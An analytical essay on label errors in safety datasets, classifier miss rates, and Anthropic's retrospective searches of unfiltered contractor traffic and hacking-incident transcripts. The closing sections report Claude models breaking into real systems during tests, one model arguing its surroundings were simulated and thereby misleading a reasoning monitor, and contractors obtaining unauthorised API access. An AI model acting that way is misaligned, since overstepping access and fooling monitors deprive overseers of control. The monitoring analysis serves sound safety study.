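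People then checked 2,000 Civil Comments labels for toxicity. They found 415 wrong among 1,000 that the algorithm had flagged, and 189 wrong among 1,000 unflagged labels chosen at random. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm detected 69% of the errors, or 415 out of 604. But it flagged only 4.8% of the dataset, so each unflagged label checked represents about 20 times as many labels as each flagged one. After weighting for this, about 20% of all labels were wrong, and the algorithm had found only a tenth of those.

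Its corrections also repeated the original problem of labelling harmless comments as toxic. Of the 1,000 flagged comments, it relabelled 903 as toxic, and people agreed with only 342 of these changes. The other 561, or 62%, were harmless and would have entered the cleaned dataset with the wrong label.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) likewise found many errors outside the items flagged as suspicious in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Experts judged that about 16% of the unflagged images they checked had wrong labels.

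Newer audits of safety data use different methods. *CourtGuard* reviewed items on which its own judge disagreed with the dataset, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with the judge. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) needed no new labels to audit BeaverTails, because one release of 33,396 rows contains only 11,088 distinct pairs, and many copies of the same pair have different labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF test set, which records which of two responses people preferred. It picked out 450 suspicious pairs and had three language models decide whether the labels were wrong.

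| Audit | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | BeaverTails | 7.0% of labels changed |
| Zhu and colleagues | SafeRLHF | 4.5% changed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% changed |
| *CourtGuard* | 150 BeaverTails pairs | 14.7% changed |
| *CourtGuard* | 270 ToxicChat items | 14.4% changed |
| *Feedback Gerrymandering* | 11,088 BeaverTails pairs | 27.7% with conflicting labels |
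| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | 8,552 HH-RLHF pairs | 2.2% wrong by one model's verdict, 0.4% by all three |

None of these figures is a clean estimate of the error rate. CourtGuard's audit covered only disagreements with its own judge, so every change favoured that judge, and one version's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 75% to 89%. Many of the changes also reflect a different policy rather than a mistake. For example, some ToxicChat items had no response, which makes them safe if the label describes the response, but the original label described the user's message. In HH-RLHF, the number of errors falls from 191 to 38 when all three models must agree.

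Even a small share of wrong labels can lower the scores of good models. On the labelling errors confirmed by the audit of HH-RLHF, the tested models' answers differed from the human label 73% to 83% of the time, and each difference counted as a mistake by the model.

### Why Llama Guard 4 missed half of BeaverTails

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, try to repair this with a small network that reads the model's activations and sends harmful prompts to a refusal. They compare it with Llama Guard 4 on three sets of harmful prompts. Lower figures are better:

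| System | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | BeaverTails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 53.6% |
| HyperSafe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The table lists all of these as harmful rates, but Llama Guard 4's 53.6% must be the share of prompts it failed to flag. With no filter, the fine-tuned models gave harmful output on 22.4% of the same BeaverTails prompts on average, and the worst of them did on 41.7%. Adding a filter can't raise the rate to 53.6%. HyperSafe's 0.1% does measure harmful output. If 22.4% of the prompts that Llama Guard missed led to harmful output, its comparable figure would be about 12%.

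Llama Guard misses 53.6% of the prompts labelled harmful in BeaverTails, but only 6.5% of those in AdvBench. Wrong labels could explain the whole gap only if about half of the BeaverTails prompts were harmless and Llama Guard rightly passed them. The audits that changed labels found about 7% and 15% of them wrong, but they examined question-answer pairs, not these 700 prompts. If 15% of the prompts are harmless and Llama Guard passed them all, it still misses about 45% of the rest, and wrong labels would account for less than a fifth of the gap.

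Different definitions of harm probably explain some more of the misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) lists 14 harm areas in BeaverTails, including "controversial topics and politics" and "non-violent unethical behaviour". Llama Guard 4 has no close match for either. If the 700 prompts divide evenly among the areas, Llama Guard misses all 100 in these two, and 15% of the others are harmless, it would still miss about 36% of the remaining prompts.

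Much of the gap therefore looks like a real weakness. *CourtGuard* supports this, since Llama Guard 4 was right on only 63% of the BeaverTails pairs even after the label corrections, compared with 89% for WildGuard. The fine-tuned models also gave harmful output about as often on BeaverTails as on AdvBench (22.4% and 23.3%), which would be surprising if half of the BeaverTails prompts were harmless. These similar rates are weak evidence, because a classifier from the BeaverTails project judged the outputs.

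Labels may matter more for HyperSafe's own result. Its network learned from about 7,000 other BeaverTails prompts, used as harmful examples, and from ordinary task questions, such as arithmetic and trivia, used as harmless ones. It could have learned to flag anything that resembles BeaverTails, including the harmless questions in it, and still score close to 0% here. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly fell, but few of those tasks include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about poisonous plants. Aliev and colleagues report no over-refusal test, though XSTest would have been an obvious choice.

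### Cleaning the labels, and what it costs

It is cheapest to start with the prompts labelled harmful. At one minute per prompt and $25 an hour, rereading the 4,740 in the example costs about $2,000. Rereading the other 95,260 prompts would cost almost $40,000 and find at most 200 harmful ones. If the budget covers only one dataset, it should probably be the test set, which is usually small and affects every model's score. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) argues that errors in test labels do at least as much damage as errors in training labels.

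An algorithm can narrow the search further. Zhu and colleagues estimate that theirs saves about 90% of the human work of finding toxic comments labelled "non-toxic", assuming that 3% of all comments are mislabelled this way. People still have to confirm each change, because in the check of 1,000 flagged labels, accepting every correction would have fixed 415 labels and broken 585.

Having three people reread the 4,740 prompts would cost about $6,000. Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents per judgement for Civil Comments, and at that rate ten judgements for each of two million comments in seven categories come to about $2 million. Extra judgements often don't settle whether a text is harmful. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

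A majority vote gives such items a single label but hides why people disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by an unclear policy, and by different values. Better instructions help with misunderstandings, but they can't settle whether a chatbot should contradict a user who says the Earth is flat or just change the subject. Some annotators in DICES considered changing the subject unsafe, though the experts considered it safe. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the developer has to decide what it wants, since adding annotators won't settle the question.

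Keeping each person's vote in the dataset preserves the disagreement and takes almost no extra work once people have voted. Anyone who uses the data still has to choose a cut-off, such as the 0.1 in Civil Comments, and should report results for more than one cut-off.

A separate "ambiguous" class also changes the measured failure rate. Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 test prompts into 900 harmful, 60 ambiguous and 40 harmless. The model gives harmful help on five of the harmful prompts and answers 30 of the ambiguous ones. Its failure rate is 0.6% if the ambiguous prompts are excluded, and 3.6% if they are included and every answer to them counts as a failure. Publishing both figures is more honest than choosing one, but the range becomes useless if reviewers label every difficult prompt ambiguous.

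Building the label into the data avoids some of this work. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of texts that are identical except for the few words that decide the label. This makes it easy to produce a million examples, and a classifier can't succeed by reacting to the words that both texts share. But human annotators still supply some of the labels, and the pairs don't reflect the mix of requests in live use.

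Deleting items with suspicious labels is quick, but it can make a model look safer than it is. *SafeLens* (2026), which filters a video safety dataset, acknowledges that its method may discard some correct labels along with the wrong ones. The correctly labelled items lost this way are likely to be hard cases, because unusual prompts, like mislabelled ones, disagree with their neighbours. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 0.5% on 950 harmful prompts, and most of the failures come from 100 hard prompts, on which it fails 4% of the time. If cleaning removes 60 of the hard prompts, the failure rate on the remaining 890 drops to about 0.26%, and the model appears nearly twice as safe even though it hasn't changed.

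A developer should keep the original labels and score models on both the original and corrected versions. *DRAFT* (2026) corrected disputed labels in a safety test for AI agents with help from GPT-5.2 and reported scores on the corrected set, but it recommends that others use the original labels. Scores on the original labels stay comparable with older results, and the developer can use a large difference between the two versions to find prompts that need rereading.

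## Searching 133 million unfiltered exchanges after the fact

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a real count that followed most of these steps. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but often not well enough to stop a would-be attacker.

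The models' own safety training presumably still made them refuse most requests for help with weapons.

### The missing log

When a filter blocks a response, it normally also logs the conversation, and reviewers can start from those records. Here, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Staff had no such records, so they had to run a new judge over all the raw transcripts.

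A search after the fact can't block the original exchanges, but it can use a better model than the ones available when the lapse in filtering began. Anthropic can also repeat the search with another judge as long as it keeps the transcripts.

### From 1,197 flags to 62 transcripts

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Staff then sorted the high-risk flags by where they came from:

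| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

People at Anthropic then read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web, but a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either research or a weapon.

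Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts from 133 million exchanges, or about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. One transcript can hold many exchanges, so the share of transcripts flagged depends on their average length. If the average transcript had five exchanges, there were about 26.6 million transcripts, and Sonnet flagged one in 22,000. If the average was two, it flagged one in 56,000. The Next Web doesn't give the average and says only that the conversations were mostly short.

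Sonnet also read only the users' messages and not the models' answers, so its flags mark harmful requests. The search therefore doesn't give a residual rate of harmful outputs, even for the traffic it covered.

The precision of the flags depends on whether Sonnet was meant to find harmful requests or actual misuse. Many of the 378 red-teaming flags were probably correct as detections of harmful requests, since writing such requests was the point of the exercise. But people confirmed no misuse in the 92 flagged transcripts they read.

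The review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of its vendors before April 2026. If that person had taken a red-teaming job, their transcripts would have been among the 378. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from this group and contained no misuse, the 95% upper bound on misuse in the whole group is 34 transcripts, or 9%. Reading the other 348 would have taken about 17 hours at three minutes each, but it might not have settled whether any were misuse, because an attacker working as a red-teamer would type much the same things as other red-teamers.

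### What finding nothing rules out

Suppose the traffic contained K cases of misuse, and the whole procedure had a probability s of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing all of them is (1 − s)ᴷ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the number of cases:

K = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

| Chance of catching each case (s) | 95% upper bound on cases |
|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | about 1 |
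| 0.78 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | about 4 |
| 0.1 | about 28 |
| 0.01 | about 298 |

Sonnet read all 133 million exchanges, so there is no sampling error and the bound depends only on s. A clean search of a thousand transcripts with the same s would give the same bound.

A case counts toward s only if it survives every step. If Sonnet flags 90% of cases, staff set aside half of those because of their source, and a reader recognises 90% of the rest, s is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.4. The bound is then about 6 cases, even though the judge and the readers are quite accurate.

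The 0.78 in the table is Zhang and colleagues' figure for Claude's self-assessment. That figure and their 94% for high-priority conversations may not apply here, because their judge ran at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 266,000 false flags on 26.6 million transcripts. Sonnet produced 1,197 high-risk flags in total, so its threshold for "high risk" must have been far stricter, and a stricter threshold usually misses more. On the other hand, a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon may be easier to recognise than the average violation. A value of s as low as 0.01 would be surprising, but anything from 0.1 to 0.9 seems possible.

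The assumption that Sonnet detects each transcript independently is also doubtful. If one contractor wrote 100 harmful transcripts in a code that Sonnet couldn't read, Sonnet would miss all 100. The bound therefore applies to separate people or methods, each of which could account for many transcripts. Someone who kept changing their approach would be easier to catch. With an independent 50% chance of detection on each of ten attempts, they would escape detection entirely about one time in a thousand.

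### How to test the search

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is the usual way to look for missed harm in live traffic, but it would be of limited help here. If people read 5,000 of the 26.6 million and found no misuse, the upper bound would still be about 16,000 missed cases. Lowering the bound to 28, the figure for s = 0.1, would require reading about 2.7 million transcripts, a tenth of the total, and finding no misuse.

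Sampling only the transcripts most likely to contain missed cases would be far more efficient. Suppose 20,000 unflagged transcripts discuss pathogens or toxins. If reviewers read 2,000 of them and found no missed cases, they could estimate that the whole group contains at most about 30. This search would still leave out anyone who avoided the obvious words.

Anthropic could also estimate Sonnet's sensitivity from the red-teaming exercises. It should know which contractors it asked to seek help with biological weapons, and can check how many of their harmful transcripts Sonnet flagged. If Sonnet flagged 378 out of 500, its sensitivity would be about 76%. Even a test on 50 known harmful transcripts would be useful. If Sonnet flagged them all, its sensitivity on that kind of material would be at least 94%, with 95% confidence. Covert attempts may be harder to spot than a red-teamer's, so the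 true figure could be lower.

The Next Web's account of the search mentions neither a sensitivity test nor a sample of unflagged transcripts. A reader would need at least one of these to choose a row in the table of bounds.

### Anthropic's conclusion and its critics

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. But it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its other safeguards. It also changed its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", which ai.rud.is called a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic made the change because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms.

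In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the "low" rating for now and agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the main worry, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. He puts less weight on the conversations being short, since someone planning an attack may be stuck on a single problem that one answer could solve.

The feedback platforms had a second failure in the same period. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Searching the feedback transcripts can't set an upper limit on misuse through a route that nobody knew to search.

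### 481 million transcripts and four incidents

Anthropic ran into that problem when it looked for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two rounds of searching. The first covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. But the automated search that assembled those transcripts had left out a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

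The first round therefore found three of the four known incidents (75%). One of the three consisted of four runs against the same target, so the first round found six of the seven known runs (86%). Better judging would not have raised either figure, because no judge had seen the missing transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, but this does not show how many milder ones there were.

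Finding the four known incidents again is a rough test of the search's sensitivity, and a better one than The Next Web describes for the contractor search. But with only four incidents, a perfect result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, and at that level about four more incidents could have gone unnoticed. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like and they all came from evaluations built by the same partner. An incident that left no address in the transcript would not have reached the second stage.

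The second stage can also fail by discarding true positives. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious of the incidents because Claude Mythos 5 had argued that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. The 481-million-transcript search caught that incident, so its second stage evidently worked better. According to thezvi's reading of the *Risk Report*, second-stage filters in Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use cut false positives about 185-fold but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives. A similar loss in the larger search would push s below one half.

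Critics have concentrated on how long the incidents went unnoticed. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April 2026, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident, which became public later, dates from January, so it took about seven months to find. Because of the delay, thezvi doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. He says the model had open internet access in the 141,000 transcripts, whereas Anthropic says only that the model could have had access, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

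METR is now investigating the four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could find any other sets that Anthropic's searches left out.
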